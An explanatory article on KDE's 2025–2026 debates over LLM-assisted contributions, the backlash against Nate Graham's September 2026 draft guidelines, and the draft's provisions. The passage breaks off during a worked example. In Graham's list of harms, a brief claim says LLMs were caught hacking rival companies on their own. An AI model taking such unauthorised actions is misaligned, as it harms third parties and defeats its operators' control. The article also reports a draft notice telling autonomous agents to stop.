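# KDE's draft LLM guidelines and the backlash of September 2026

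## KDE and its debates over AI contributions before September 2026

In September 2026 Nate Graham, a developer in the free-software community KDE, proposed tighter rules on how contributors may use large language models (LLMs), AI that writes text and code on request. By his account, people mostly from outside KDE derailed the discussion by fighting over the morality of AI, and KDE took the draft down. On 23 September he published an explanation and apology, *KDE and AI, and you, and me* (2026).

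By September 2026, KDE's developers had been arguing about AI for sixteen months and already had some rules. The way KDE works explains much about how those rules came about and why they were loose.

### The community and its association

KDE makes Plasma, a graphical desktop for Linux, and many applications, including the painting program Krita, the text editor Kate and the video editor Kdenlive. It is not a company. KDE calls itself a free software community in a self-description that GitLab reproduced when KDE was considering a move to GitLab's software. "Free" means that anyone may read, change and share the code. Such software is often called FOSS, for free and open-source software. Many of KDE's contributors are volunteers, and some are paid for their work.

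KDE e.V. is a registered association (*eingetragener Verein*) under German law. *What is KDE e.V.* describes it as the non-profit that represents the project in legal and financial matters. Its members elect a board, and it also has supporting members who provide material support. The association owns the KDE trademarks, helps to run the servers and handles legal questions, including an agreement that lets contributors consolidate the copyright on KDE's code. It also raises money for developer meetings and runs Akademy, KDE's yearly conference. In an interview for the association's fifteenth anniversary (KDE, 2012), a board member said that the outside world needs a formal counterpart because it "can't deal with a fuzzy thing like 'the KDE community'".

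That fuzziness matters for any rule on AI. The board distributes money and runs a non-profit, while the everyday rules on code come from the community's wiki and the habits of individual projects. So the proposals of 2025 and 2026 went to developers' mailing lists, where any subscriber could object and nobody called a vote.

"Contributor" is also a loose term. According to KDE's *Infrastructure/Get a Developer Account*, anyone with an ordinary KDE Identity account can propose a change to the code. People who have done development work for some time, and whose changes or translations have gone in "without drama", may be encouraged to apply for a developer account, which lets them formally approve other people's changes and merge them into the code. KDE also has translators, documentation writers and a promotion team, which plays a small part in the events below.

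Most of the people who shaped the mailing-list debates were regular developers. In April 2026 Graham counted each developer's commits (recorded changes to the code) to plasma-workspace, the core of Plasma, over the previous year. Vlad Zahorodnii came first with 116. Graham had 78, Harald Sitter 37 and Akseli Lahtinen 25. All four appear below.

### How a change gets into KDE's code

To change a KDE program, a contributor edits a copy of its code and opens a merge request, a proposal to add the change to the official version. The contributor describes what the change does and why, and other people then review it. Contributors open merge requests on invent.kde.org, where, according to KDE's *Infrastructure/GitLab*, the community hosts and reviews its code. Bug reports go to a separate site.

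Krita's *Advanced Merge Request Guide* describes what a review involves. The most important check is whether the program still builds with the change, so the reviewer has to apply it on their own machine and compile the program. The reviewer then runs the program and tries the affected functions to see whether it crashes. Later checks cover memory leaks, the automated tests, the permitted features of the programming language and the house style. Krita welcomes reviews from anyone who can carry out these checks, although some changes need a specialist.

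If the reviewers are satisfied, someone with a developer account approves the merge request and merges it. The change then enters the code's permanent history along with its commit message, a short text that explains the change for later readers. Each piece of software has at least one maintainer, a contributor who is responsible for it and reviews and accepts changes to it. When a reviewer and a contributor cannot agree, the maintainer's view carries particular weight.

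KDE had general rules for code contributions long before chatbots became a concern. *Policies/Commit Policy* reminds developers that a commit affects everyone else who works on the code and stays public forever. Developers must test their changes, fix what they break, respect maintainers' policies and settle disagreements by discussion. They must not commit code they do not understand, and the policy gives the example of a fix that stops a crash without its author knowing what caused it.

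All of this assumes that a merge request takes its author some effort, but with an LLM it doesn't have to. A person can ask for a change and submit the result without reading it, leaving a reviewer to build, run and try to understand something nobody has thought about. Developers use the term "AI slop" for machine-generated code or text that its sender has not checked or understood. Slop also turns up in bug reports, where somebody has to work out whether the bug exists. Graham wrote in September 2026 that slop merge requests were burning people out.

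### May 2025: a request for a sign

The first of the earlier attempts began on 12 May 2025, when Akseli Lahtinen wrote to kde-devel, a KDE developer mailing list, in a thread called *Disallow or discourage use of "AI" tools* (2025). He reported that KDE's projects, bug reports and forums were getting a lot of AI slop, and that long issues full of machine-made nonsense took up everyone's time because somebody had to decide whether they were serious. He didn't object to people using the tools in their own projects, but he wanted an official notice asking them not to bring slop into KDE's shared spaces. He pointed to Loupe, the rival GNOME desktop's image viewer, which had stopped accepting AI-generated contributions.

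Within the hour Jin Liu, another contributor, asked whether this included suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as the programmer types. Liu estimated that Copilot was typing about 70% of his code and commit messages, but he accepted a suggestion only when it matched what he already had in mind. He saw no difference between that and the completion that code editors and Chinese input methods had offered for years.

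Lahtinen answered that he held two positions. His "pragmatic" stance was that he saw little problem as long as the code worked and did not overcomplicate things. His "more idealistic" stance was to ban the tools throughout KDE because of how unethical they can be and their ecological impact. He added that he was writing mainly because he was worried about machine-written bug reports and wanted to be rid of the spam.

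The pragmatic and idealistic stances differ over good code generated by an LLM. The idealistic objection to such code rests entirely on its origin, which a reviewer taking the pragmatic stance can ignore. Lahtinen took the pragmatic stance in all his later proposals, though he said openly that he would have preferred the idealistic one.

Others on the list were less willing to separate slop from AI in general. Justin Zobel fully supported Lahtinen, arguing that most AI tools take code without attribution. In an offshoot of the thread, *Disallow or discourage use of "AI" tools (Christoph Cullmann)*, Felix Ernst suggested that KDE might even advertise Plasma as "free of AI". He thought this did not need to be fully true, since public messages have to be simple and the pro-AI side already had plenty of marketing. Kharlamov replied that a wholly anti-AI stance would do harm and force maintainers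 to remove features such as an AI completion plugin for Kate. Some people in KDE were already using AI. One participant reported that AI models, with careful manual review, had helped to modernise KDE's Russian website, work its volunteers would not otherwise have had time to do.

Julius Künzel, a KDE developer, doubted that a rule was the right response to Lahtinen's specific complaint. He had not seen such a report himself, but from the description he thought it was off-topic, and KDE could treat it as spam regardless of what had produced it. He said a policy would not keep bots away, but it might help with people who used AI to write poor reports about real bugs.

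Graham joined in a few days later. He warned that the topic was complex and could go on for ages, and he linked to a rule that contributions should not be obviously AI-made. He thought LLM output was fine if a person had skilfully adapted or rewritten it, and that no policy could have prevented this anyway. Liu found this acceptable. He took "not obviously AI" to mean roughly "not obviously below human level", and he thought KDE would be wise to avoid a firm stance on a divisive social and political question.

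Zobel objected that even adapted output might contain code whose licence was incompatible with KDE's. He granted that nobody could stop contributors from passing AI code off as their own, but he wanted KDE to reduce its liability as far as possible. He suggested adding a checkbox to every merge request and bug report for contributors to declare that they had not used AI. About twenty minutes later, Liu replied by declaring that Copilot had played a part in most of his contributions, and said he would not mind if KDE e.V. removed all his commits. His reply exposed a practical problem with the checkbox, because KDE's repositories already contained code that could not have met the requirement.

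On the same morning, Juraj Oravec said that KDE already had rules for this, citing the Commit Policy's passages about thinking twice and not committing code one does not understand. He had a point about code, but the passages do not cover bug reports or forum posts, which had prompted the thread.

Lahtinen returned to the discussion on 26 May with a compromise. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had suffered badly from AI-written submissions and had drawn up what he called rather pragmatic guidelines. He suggested that KDE might adopt something similar. He still preferred to disallow the tools on ethical grounds, but he could accept the milder approach as long as KDE had *some* guidelines. KDE still had no guidelines six months later.

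### November 2025: a policy becomes a guideline

The matter came up again when somebody asked KDE what its policy on AI was and the promotion team did not know what to reply. On 24 November, Lahtinen sent a *Super Simple AI Policy proposal* (2025) to kde-core-devel, the list for KDE's core developers. He wanted some text to show to people who asked. He added that he had never used the tools and had no interest in them, in case anyone was about to send him hate mail for liking or disliking AI.

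Lahtinen's draft closely followed the policy of Mesa, which supplies much of the graphics-driver code on Linux. Contributors are always responsible for their changes, whether they wrote the code themselves, got it from an LLM or another person, or copied it from the internet. They must do their best to understand what a change does and be able to justify it. They may use any tool to help with this, but the expectations stay the same. Lahtinen meant to end the draft with links to tutorials, since he expected many newcomers to believe that "the magic box" could generate fixes for everything.

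Under the draft, the old rule that contributors must understand their code also covers code generated by LLMs. The draft does not ban such code or require contributors to disclose it. Lahtinen acknowledged that experienced developers would find the rule obvious, but he was writing for people who did not.

Harald Sitter approved it within 45 minutes, but he found the sentence on attribution unclear. He would have left it out, because a developer might well want to credit a helpful tool such as clazy, a program that checks code for common mistakes. He suggested putting the text in the policies section of KDE's wiki, perhaps in the Commit Policy itself.

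Zahorodnii raised more serious objections later that morning. He said that code from another person needs a licence, and that code copied from the internet without one was unacceptable. KDE could not verify that contributors never did this, but it should not write a text suggesting that they might. He also objected that the attribution sentence assumed an answer to the unsettled legal question of who owns what an LLM produces. He listed several schools of thought. On one, the model is a clever autocomplete and the work belongs to whoever wrote the originals. On another, typing a request takes too little creative effort to earn a copyright. On a third, the output differs enough from its sources to count as transformed. He thought each had some merit, and that KDE would do best to take no position until the law was settled.

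Lahtinen was content with that, but it did not answer his original question of what KDE should say to people who ask. Zahorodnii agreed that reviewers should reject a merge request whose author does not understand it at all, but thought this would be hard to detect because the author could have the LLM answer the reviewer's questions. He did not think KDE should announce that it approved or rejected AI, and supported at most "some vague guidelines for maintainers and developers but nothing strict".

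Lahtinen was fairly enthusiastic about this and suggested that, instead of a policy, KDE could have a guideline for maintainers on handling such cases. Sitter said it belonged in the wiki's section for guidelines and how-tos. The exchange ended less than ten hours after it began.

Lahtinen did not mind what the text was called, so the concession was small for him, but it changed what KDE would get. He had set out to write an answer for outsiders and newcomers, and ended up with a plan for advice to maintainers, in a part of the wiki that holds recommendations. The developers had not resolved the legal objection either, but had agreed to write something that did not depend on the answer.

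### March 2026: the wiki page

KDE's first general text on AI contributions took almost four months. On 14 March 2026 Lahtinen told the list that he had written a draft on a community wiki page called "Maintainers and Contributions". He admitted that he had not expected it to go live immediately, so the text took effect more or less by accident. He welcomed feedback.

The page covered more than AI, and much of the feedback concerned a section headed "Avoid proprietary tools". Liu wondered whether KDE was only encouraging contributors who write code in a free-of-charge but proprietary editor to try an open alternative, or requiring them to switch, as it set requirements under "Check the licenses" and "Be patient". Albert Astals Cid settled the question by proposing that tools everyone must use to work on a program have to be free software, while people can run what they like on their own computers,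 provided the tool places no restrictions on its output. For example, a developer may scan code with a proprietary checker but may not commit an icon as a Photoshop file, because everyone who wanted to edit the icon would then need Photoshop. Lahtinen rewrote the section on 18 March under the title "Prefer FOSS tools when you can" and invited others to edit the page as well.

Astals Cid's test applies to most of the well-known LLM services because they are proprietary. Under the test, a contributor may consult one privately, but a KDE project could not require contributors to use one to work on its code.

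The legal question came up again and was still not settled. Chris Rizzitello asked whether the page should warn that LLM-generated code has an unknown licence, if any licence applies. Lahtinen offered to link to proper legal documents if somebody could find them, so that people could judge for themselves.

The page made contributors who used AI responsible for what they committed and required them to check the licences of what they brought in. Its "Artificial Intelligence Tools" section covered what credit a tool may receive, and became the most visible part of the page when developers applied it in July 2026.

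Benson Muite, who wanted to bring a project called Mankala into KDE, asked on 21 July how a contributor should acknowledge a coding agent, an AI system that does programming tasks with some independence. Christoph Cullmann, in *Commit sigining and message policy* (2026), replied that KDE had explicitly stated that authorship is for humans and that contributors must not list a code assistant as an author or name it in a commit with a tag such as "Co-authored-by". On the same day Zahorodnii defended the same view on the mailing list of Qt, the toolkit KDE builds its software on, where developers were discussing the Linux kernel's convention of an "Assisted-by" tag, a line in the commit message that names the AI tool. Zahorodnii, in *AI-generated contributions to Qt* (2026), thought that such tags act as advertisements, since nobody records which editor they typed in. He called this the KDE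 position and linked to the AI section of the wiki page.

Muite was not quite satisfied. He questioned whether it was acceptable for Ruqola, a KDE chat program, to have a file of instructions for the AI model Claude in its repository. The commit message openly identified the file as generated by Claude. Muite noted that KDE had no policy on using generative AI for programming, and that users might want to know which programs contained its output so they could avoid them or stay with older versions. He and Cullmann were both right, because KDE had told contributors how to credit an AI tool but never whether they could use one.

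Over the following days, the discussion moved toward a compromise. Albert Vaca Cintora appreciated it when people named the agent they had used in the description of a merge request, and found the Ruqola commit harmless. Lahtinen agreed about the description but did not want the tool named in the commit message. He also asked people to write their own descriptions, because the tools produce long texts that tempt readers to skim past the important parts. Under this approach, a reviewer could learn about the AI if the contributor chose to mention it, but somebody reading the code's history years later would have to find the old merge request.

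The wiki page was still in place at that point. In his account of September, Graham reports the removal of his own draft but no change to the wiki page.

### A ban for Summer of Code, and discretion elsewhere

Newcomers in Google Summer of Code faced a much stricter rule. In this programme, Google supports new contributors while they spend some months on a project for an open-source organisation, with experienced developers as mentors. Google let the organisations set their own rules on AI-generated code. In its *Guidance for GSoC Contributors using AI tooling in GSoC 2026*, it tells participants to check with their organisation, since each has its own viewpoint. The concern Google heard most often from mentors was that AI hinders learning.

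As of August 2026, KDE's *GSoC* page barred applicants from using AI for proposals, code, merge request descriptions or commit messages. Applicants with weak English still had to write in English themselves, because KDE would rather talk to a human than read a machine translation. The page also ruled out merge requests with AI-generated code because, it said, KDE cares about licensing, ethics and the environment and AI does not.

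These are the reasons behind Lahtinen's idealistic stance, and KDE acted on them in its Summer of Code rule. A ban is easier to justify there than across the whole community, because mentors give months of attention to people who are there to learn, and KDE chooses whom to accept. But the page calls the rule "KDE stance", and some readers took it as KDE's general position. Early in 2026 a user asked how much AI-written code was going into KDE's software, in a KDE forum thread called *How much vibe coding is being used*. (Vibe coding means accepting what an AI writes without reviewing it.) Somebody posted the Summer of Code rule, noting that it was for participants in the programme, and the user was pleased to see "KDE's stance as stated". Another participant then clarified that KDE had no ban on writing code with AI, and that Lahtinen's November thread had left the decision to each project's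 maintainers.

Individual KDE projects made different decisions about LLM use. Krita's maintainer wanted no LLM-generated code in the program, and said so on Krita's forum in *Policy on LLM code?*, in reply to someone who had built a feature with an LLM. At least one other Krita developer agreed. The person who asked had looked for a written policy and found none, which that developer explained by saying that most of the team did not want to be shouted at by AI enthusiasts who neither used Krita nor contributed to it. Ruqola, meanwhile, kept its instructions for Claude publicly visible. A newcomer could not infer one KDE project's rules from another's, and could learn Krita's only by asking.

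The broadest public argument before September began around 18 April 2026, when a user opened a forum thread titled *(Sorry to bring up a contentious topic) KDE & AI/LLM policy*. The first reply pointed to the wiki page, calling it "not a policy exactly". The thread grew very long, and Graham took part. Most of the arguments made for and against a ban in September had already appeared there, but the thread didn't lead to any rule changes. One contributor thought the existing arrangement, "project maintainers decide", was still the best available, although not the one they wanted. Another thought contributors should now debate the issue and set guidelines, because the uncertainty would otherwise cause more controversy.

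### The rule on the eve of the dispute

KDE had debated AI contributions before the September dispute, but it had never taken a position as a community on whether contributors may use LLMs. Outside accounts could leave the impression that it had been starting from nothing. In *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want* (2026), GNOME developer Jordan Petridis described Graham's draft as a proposal "to define an official" policy on AI, a description that the word "official" makes defensible. Slashdot's *KDE and GNOME Developers Ponder How to Handle AI-Generated Contributions* (2026) presented both communities as still considering the matter.

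KDE did have rules for contributors who used LLMs. In early September 2026, ordinary contributors could submit LLM-generated code unless the program's maintainer refused it. They had to understand the code and take responsibility for it, and were expected to check its licence. They could name the tool in the merge request but not credit it in the commit. Summer of Code participants could not use AI for their code or texts.

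The general guidelines gave maintainers little support. They were on a wiki page that anyone could edit, and they left each maintainer to decide what to accept and to defend that decision to disappointed contributors. In the summer of 2026, a developer asked on a mailing list what to do about the flood of slop merge requests. Graham recalled that everyone agreed they were unwelcome, but several people wanted an official policy so that they would not all have to work it out alone. He wrote a first draft in response.

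## How the September 2026 dispute unfolded

In his first draft, Graham made clear that KDE did not want slop merge requests and that maintainers could ignore or close them. The response was mostly favourable, and the draft caused no public trouble. One developer asked to continue the work somewhere "more modern and capable". Graham then got busy and left the draft alone for several weeks.

This account comes from Nate Graham's post of 23 September, which describes the dispute in 22 steps. He called the timeline verifiable but did not date any of the steps or link to the mailing-list thread or the draft. Press reports give some of the dates and contradict him on several points.

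### The outcry over an Akademy talk

While the draft was idle, people online noticed a talk in the Akademy programme and "created drama around it", as Graham put it. The Akademy team (2026) had published the programme online on 15 July, with a welcome event in Graz on 18 September followed by two full days of talks.

In their talk, "What would it take? A lovable, sovereign, AI-native KDE", Eva Brucherseifer and Jan Mühlig proposed a Plasma built around a personal AI model for each user. The two had carried out a usability study of KDE's desktop in 2003. Their entry in the KDE conference programme (2026) offered the audience a concrete proposal "to react to or tear apart". They planned a 30-minute presentation that anyone could interrupt and 10 minutes of questions. The day before the talk, *KDE faz 30 anos e debate-se um desktop nativo de IA* (2026), in the Portuguese Pixel Magazine, predicted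 that the idea would divide the audience and alarm people who worry about privacy or are tired of buzzwords.

Brucherseifer and Mühlig wanted to change what the desktop does for its users, while Graham wanted to limit how contributors use LLMs to write its code. A person could easily support one aim and oppose the other. But somebody who first heard of the talk and the guidelines in the same week could mistake the guidelines, which permit some LLM use, for a step towards the AI-native desktop.

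The two speakers gave their talk on Sunday 20 September, the date on the recording of Mühlig's *What would it take?* (2026). Graham wrote that, from what he had been told, it met "a fairly chilly reception". His 21 September blog post, *How I write documentation* (2026), mentions that he was in Graz that week, but he did not claim to have attended the talk. He reported that a workshop on the same topic on 21 September went no better. So the idea that had upset people online seems to have found little support among the KDE contributors who heard it.

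Graham later tried to reassure those who were still worried. He wrote that the speakers had been important to KDE in past decades but had contributed nothing recently apart from the talk. He said their idea did not reflect the direction of KDE or Plasma, that he did not think it ever would, and that people could safely ignore it.

### The second draft

Graham concluded that the topic was not going away. Later on the day of the workshop, he posted a second draft of his guidelines on invent.kde.org, KDE's GitLab site. The draft allowed contributors to use LLMs under strict conditions.

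By this order of events, the second draft appeared on 21 September. But the French site Goodtech reported in *24 heures pour se calmer !* (2026) that Graham submitted the proposal on 19 September and closed the discussion on 21 September. On those dates, the draft was online before Brucherseifer and Mühlig had spoken.

Graham's version is more likely. He was writing about his own actions two days after the workshop, and he tied the draft to two events whose order is easy to remember. His post on documentation from the morning of 21 September doesn't mention a dispute over LLMs, although that is weak evidence because the post was about another subject. Goodtech linked to the discussion, so its writer may have seen the page, but KDE has since hidden the page and readers can no longer check the date there.

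The difference affects how long KDE's contributors had to respond. If Goodtech is right about both dates, the discussion was open for about two days. If Graham posted the draft on 21 September and Goodtech is right only about the closing date, it was open to everyone for a few hours. Either way, the discussion took place during Akademy, which ran until 24 September according to KDE's programme, so many of the people with the most to say about the draft were probably busy.

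The accounts also differ on what prompted the proposal. Slashdot reported on 26 September that the Akademy talk had led Graham to open the discussion. That is true of the second draft, since Graham said he returned to the topic because it had persisted, but he had written the first draft weeks earlier. Readers who saw only Slashdot's report could think that KDE began writing rules because two speakers wanted more AI in the desktop.

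The two drafts had the same purpose but were received very differently. Developers discussed the first among themselves, while the second appeared on a public page when people outside KDE were already angry about AI and KDE. Because both the place and the timing had changed, it is hard to say which did more harm. The developer who asked for a better place to work on the text could hardly have foreseen the timing.

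### A quarrel, a lock and two bans

KDE contributors began discussing the second draft. According to Graham, two people whom no KDE contributor knew then turned up and started fighting with each other about the morality of AI in general, not about the proposed guidelines.

One of them tried to discredit the other by bringing up the other's Twitter posts, which Graham called odious. Graham first wrote that this person had "doxxed" the other, which means publishing private information that identifies someone, such as a home address or an employer. Readers told him that this had not happened, and he corrected his post to say that one person had exposed the other's posts.

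KDE then restricted comments on the draft to its own developers. Graham explained that in such a situation, project staff can only lock a GitLab discussion this way or hide it completely. The lock stopped the two strangers, but it also shut out everyone else without developer status on KDE's GitLab, probably including some newer contributors and people who help KDE in ways other than writing code.

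Goodtech presented the comment lock as Graham's own decision, forced on him by the violence of the exchanges. Its headline quoted a call for people to take 24 hours to calm down, which suggests that someone at first saw the lock as temporary. Slashdot attributed the warnings and restrictions to moderators. Graham did not say who had locked the comments.

KDE banned both strangers, starting with the one who had exposed the Twitter posts. It later verified the identity of the person exposed and banned them too, because their conduct outside KDE was so unacceptable that people inside KDE wanted nothing to do with them.

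Jordan Mills (2026) gave a simpler reason for the bans in *KDE AI Policy Thread Locked After Outsiders Banned*, reporting that KDE had removed both people for derailing the discussion. By Graham's account, derailment explains the lock much better than it explains the bans. The second person would presumably have been unwelcome in a KDE discussion on any subject.

### The petition, the press and the removal

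Another person from outside KDE then set up KDE for People, a website with a petition asking KDE to ban generative AI altogether. Graham found almost no known KDE contributors among the signatures and recognised only one person.

He had first described the petition as an attempt to "brigade" KDE, meaning to organise a crowd of outsiders to overwhelm a discussion. He also withdrew this word, replacing it with "pressure", after others convinced him that it was too strong. The change matters because brigading is a form of abuse, while putting pressure on an organisation is a normal purpose of a petition. Graham made both corrections between late evening on 23 September, when the old wording was still there, and 26 September, when Slashdot quoted the new wording.

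By then the story had spread well beyond KDE. On the morning of 23 September, Petridis noted that KDE was in the news and published the policy he wanted for GNOME. Goodtech's article appeared at about the same time. The next day Christian Spaan listed *No, KDE isn't turning into an AI desktop* (2026), a video from the channel The Linux Experiment, on his website. The title suggests that many viewers had confused the Akademy talk with the contribution rules. According to the chapter list, the presenter spent about five minutes on KDE's policy and eleven on whether free-software projects should accept AI at all.

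Graham thought the coverage had "varying levels of accuracy". Goodtech's article, for example, quoted passages from the draft, which few people could read afterwards, but its table comparing several projects listed KDE as having no official policy. The table did not mention the wiki page that Lahtinen had announced in March.

KDE finally removed the draft and hid the whole discussion. Mills dated this to 23 September and called it a deletion. The date fits the other evidence, because Goodtech was still linking to a locked discussion early that morning and Graham reported its removal that evening. "Hidden" is probably more accurate, since Graham had named hiding as the stronger of GitLab's two tools. Either way, people outside KDE could no longer read the proposal or see who had objected to it.

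### Who objected

Goodtech and Graham disagree most about whose opposition ended the discussion. Goodtech described a revolt by contributors from opposite sides of the community. It said many contributors refused to give proprietary models any legitimacy because of the environmental impact of data centres and because companies had trained the models on free-software developers' work, while experienced engineers pointed out that nobody could prove whether an AI had suggested a five-line function. Graham said that people "mostly outside of KDE" who disapproved of LLMs had derailed an attempt to restrict them.

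Goodtech gave no names or numbers for the revolt. It also reported a growing number of protests from outside users and said that KDE was considering limiting future debates to accredited maintainers. Graham mentioned no such plan, but if KDE was considering one, outsiders must have accounted for much of the trouble. Mills also supports Graham, reporting that the early replies were broadly constructive and mostly about the wording. But this support is weaker than it looks, because Mills relied on Graham for other parts of the story and may have done so here.

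The objections that Goodtech reported were familiar inside KDE, where Lahtinen himself would have preferred a ban. At least one contributor probably raised similar points about the second draft. Graham reported that KDE contributors "began to discuss" that draft but did not say what they thought of it. The favourable reception he described was for the first draft.

Graham's summary also doesn't quite fit his own timeline. He blamed the derailment on people who disapprove of LLMs, but the two strangers were fighting about the morality of AI, so presumably at least one of them was defending it. His explanation fits the petition better than the fight.

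The evidence supports Graham's account that strangers started the quarrel and KDE locked the comments in response. It does not show that KDE's contributors would have accepted the draft if the strangers had stayed away.

### Graham's explanation and apology

Graham published his post on the evening of 23 September. He left the comments open and asked people to read the whole post before replying.

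He apologised for his part in the uproar, saying his attempt at a compromise had "accidentally triggered an online shitstorm". He felt especially bad because in August he had written about keeping a community safe and containing damage before it becomes public.

He did not apologise for proposing tighter rules, or for the lock, the bans or the removal of the draft. He thought the rules would have given maintainers "certainty and cover" when rejecting slop, and stressed that the draft would have restricted LLM use further than KDE already did. He left open whether he would try again, but said he would be more careful to avoid unnecessary drama if he did, and would help anyone else who wanted to try avoid it too.

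The post also addressed rumours about money, some of them involving Omarchy, a Linux distribution created by the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson (DHH), whose political writing has made him a divisive figure in free software. Graham said that KDE e.V. had taken no money from DHH or Omarchy, and that he had taken none either, personally or through his company, Techpaladin Software, which employs KDE developers.

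KDE e.V. had, however, taken money from Framework, a company that makes repairable laptops and had had some dealings with Omarchy. Graham said the association accepted the money a year earlier, only after verifying that Framework had cut its ties with DHH and Omarchy, which he described as very limited to begin with. This was before Omarchy received what he considered a ludicrous amount of money from a gallery of villains. He added that nobody he knew in KDE wanted anything to do with Omarchy now. He offered no documents to support these claims. Even if true, the rumours would not easily explain why the draft made KDE's rules on LLMs stricter.

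Much of the post was about AI itself, and here Graham conceded a great deal to his opponents. He listed thirteen harms connected with LLMs, including stolen training data, the unclear licence of the code they produce, data centres' electricity use, rising computer hardware prices and the risk of a worldwide economic crash. He later added a fourteenth, that LLMs had been caught hacking rival companies on their own. He said he shared these concerns, but only one of the harms was the reason for his proposal, that LLMs let people who have no idea what they are doing bury maintainers in bad contributions.

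He also understood why many experts like the tools. He thought people with decades of experience could automate tedious work and get the same result as doing it by hand, though he did not use LLMs to automate his own work. He believed irresponsible use was a disaster for the learning, social skills and emotional health of people who are not yet experts. He compared the arrival of LLMs to 100 billion toaster-sized nuclear reactors falling from the sky, and admitted that he did not know what to do about it.

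Graham wanted a compromise because he thought the harm from LLMs depended largely on who used them and how carefully, and he did not expect the technology to go away. A rule against careless use follows from that view. People who give more weight to the stolen data or the electricity have less reason to be satisfied with such a rule, because careful use by an expert addresses neither problem.

At the end, Graham asked people to behave better if he or anyone else proposed such guidelines again. He asked them not to derail the process, turn it into a fight about AI in general, "try to burn each other to the ground", doxx anyone, send hate mail or try to get people fired. Slashdot included the first two of these requests in its summary of the post three days later. Graham also asked everyone to be kind, and said that nobody in free software was a "cackling techbro", except perhaps at Omarchy.

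His request not to argue about AI in general is harder to follow than the others. Supporters of a complete ban can leave out strangers' Twitter posts without weakening their case, but those who want the ban because they think the whole technology is harmful cannot explain their position without discussing the technology. Limiting the discussion to slop would therefore favour people who already accept that KDE should allow some LLM use.

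### October to December 2026

When Mills wrote about the dispute on 26 September, KDE had not decided whether Graham's draft would become policy, or in what form. A partial search of public sources found no new KDE rule on LLM use between then and early December. KDE's developers may still have discussed one on a mailing list or in private without press coverage.

KDE contributors were busy with other work. On 5 December, the newest post on Planet KDE (2026), which collects their blogs, was Volker Krause's report on four months of work on Itinerary, KDE's travel app. Unless it has changed since, the wiki page from March 2026 remains KDE's general guidance on AI contributions.

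## The draft guidelines: LLM use allowed under strict conditions

KDE hid the second draft along with the discussion, so its terms are now available mainly through two articles from that week. Mills summarised its main points in English, and Goodtech reported several clauses in French, including two that Mills did not mention. Nate Graham himself described what the first draft let maintainers do with slop.

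| Provision | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| Contributors must fully understand their code and are responsible for it | Mills; Goodtech reported a ban on vibe-coded work that its author does not understand |
| Nobody should be able to tell the result from human work | Mills; Goodtech specified the work of a human expert |
| No LLM-written text in merge requests, commit messages or replies to reviewers | Mills; Goodtech mentioned only commit messages |
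| No Assisted-by tag | Goodtech |
| Autonomous agents must stop | Goodtech, in French |
| Maintainers may ignore or close slop merge requests | Graham, about the first draft |

Mills reported that Graham described the core principle as "don't be lazy". Requiring contributors to understand their code was not new for KDE, since the Commit Policy and the March 2026 wiki page already made them responsible for it.

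Humans write plenty of bad code, so a comparison with human work is vague unless it specifies which humans. Goodtech's version, which refers to an expert, sets a much higher standard than Mills's and fits better with Graham's earlier views. In May 2025 Graham told a KDE mailing list that if he could tell someone had used AI, it was because the result wasn't good. He seems to have meant the test as a measure of quality rather than as advice on avoiding detection, though it could serve as both.

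According to Mills, the draft banned LLM-written text because it is important for people to talk to people in those places. Graham had already supported a similar rule in the same May 2025 email, where he cited existing KDE guidance against writing blog posts with AI and favoured extending it to bug reports and email. KDE already applied much the same ban in Summer of Code, and the draft would have extended it to everyone. Neither Mills nor Goodtech mentioned an exception for translation.

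This ban also supports the requirement to understand the code by closing the loophole that Zahorodnii had pointed out in Lahtinen's thread. Having an LLM answer the reviewer's questions would break a rule even if the answers were correct. Developers of the Rust programming language's compiler have a similar rule. The Rust Compiler Development Guide's *Writing LLM-created code* bans LLM-written descriptions and comments, and tells contributors to find a willing reviewer before they start writing.

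The notice to autonomous agents was for LLM systems that search a project's code for problems and submit changes by themselves. In Goodtech's French version, it told the agent to stop and to refer its operator to the policy and to donations for KDE. Such a notice works only if the agent reads and obeys it, but coding agents do take instructions from files stored with the code, and Ruqola already had such a file for Claude.

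Graham mentioned the permission to ignore or close slop only when describing his first draft. The second draft probably kept it, since he described the whole effort as a way to help maintainers who want to reject slop.

### Graham's case

Under the wiki page, maintainers had to defend their own decisions. The draft would have given them a KDE-wide rule to point to, which is the "cover" Graham wanted to provide. The permission to ignore slop would have helped even more, because a maintainer can easily spend longer explaining a rejection than the sender spent on the code.

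He also wanted to give maintainers certainty, but the draft would have done less to achieve that. Maintainers could easily have applied the rule on autonomous agents once it was clear that an agent had sent the change. It would have been harder to judge whether a contributor "fully" understood a change to a large program, which even experienced developers know only in part. Maintainers would still have had to decide unclear cases themselves, though with KDE's backing.

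Graham's second argument concerned experts. He believed they can automate tedious work without changing the result, so if KDE banned the tools, it would lose some of their time without improving the code. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects, heard something similar from developers. Its *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC* (2026) reports an apparently universal conclusion from these discussions, that LLMs help most when a very experienced developer directs them. LibreOffice's developers also still allowed some LLM use when they tightened their rules in November, as Saunders (2026) announced in *Updated (and more restrictive) policy for LLM usage in LibreOffice development*.

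Finally, Graham argued that people who dislike LLMs had helped to preserve looser rules by derailing his draft, which would have tightened them. Judging by the reported provisions, he was right that the draft was stricter. For example, it would have barred contributors from having an LLM write their merge request descriptions, which the wiki page did not prohibit.

But rules that are stricter in practice can still be more permissive in principle. An official list of conditions would have committed KDE, at least by implication, to welcoming LLM-written code that met them. Someone who thinks KDE should have nothing to do with LLMs could reasonably prefer a loose wiki page to a strict policy that approves of them. Graham's argument is much stronger for people whose main complaint is slop.

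Petridis objected to the usual form of such policies. He thought they should shape social norms and signal what behaviour a project wants, without micro-managing how developers work. Graham's draft set a norm with "Don't be lazy", but its rules on tags and commit messages also managed the work quite closely. Petridis wanted a total ban for GNOME, yet his example guidelines also required contributors to explain their changes and show that they know the problem they are working on.

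### One bug fix, sent three times

Suppose Kate, KDE's text editor, crashes when a user closes a document during a search, because the search tries to read a document that no longer exists. A three-line fix stops the search when the document closes. Kate's maintainer receives this same fix from three different senders.

The first is an expert who asked an LLM for the fix, checked every line, and tested it by closing documents during searches. The expert writes the description and commit message personally and can explain why the crash happened. The draft permits this merge request, and the maintainer reviews it like any other. The commit carries no Assisted-by tag, and as far as the reports show, the expert does not have to mention the LLM.

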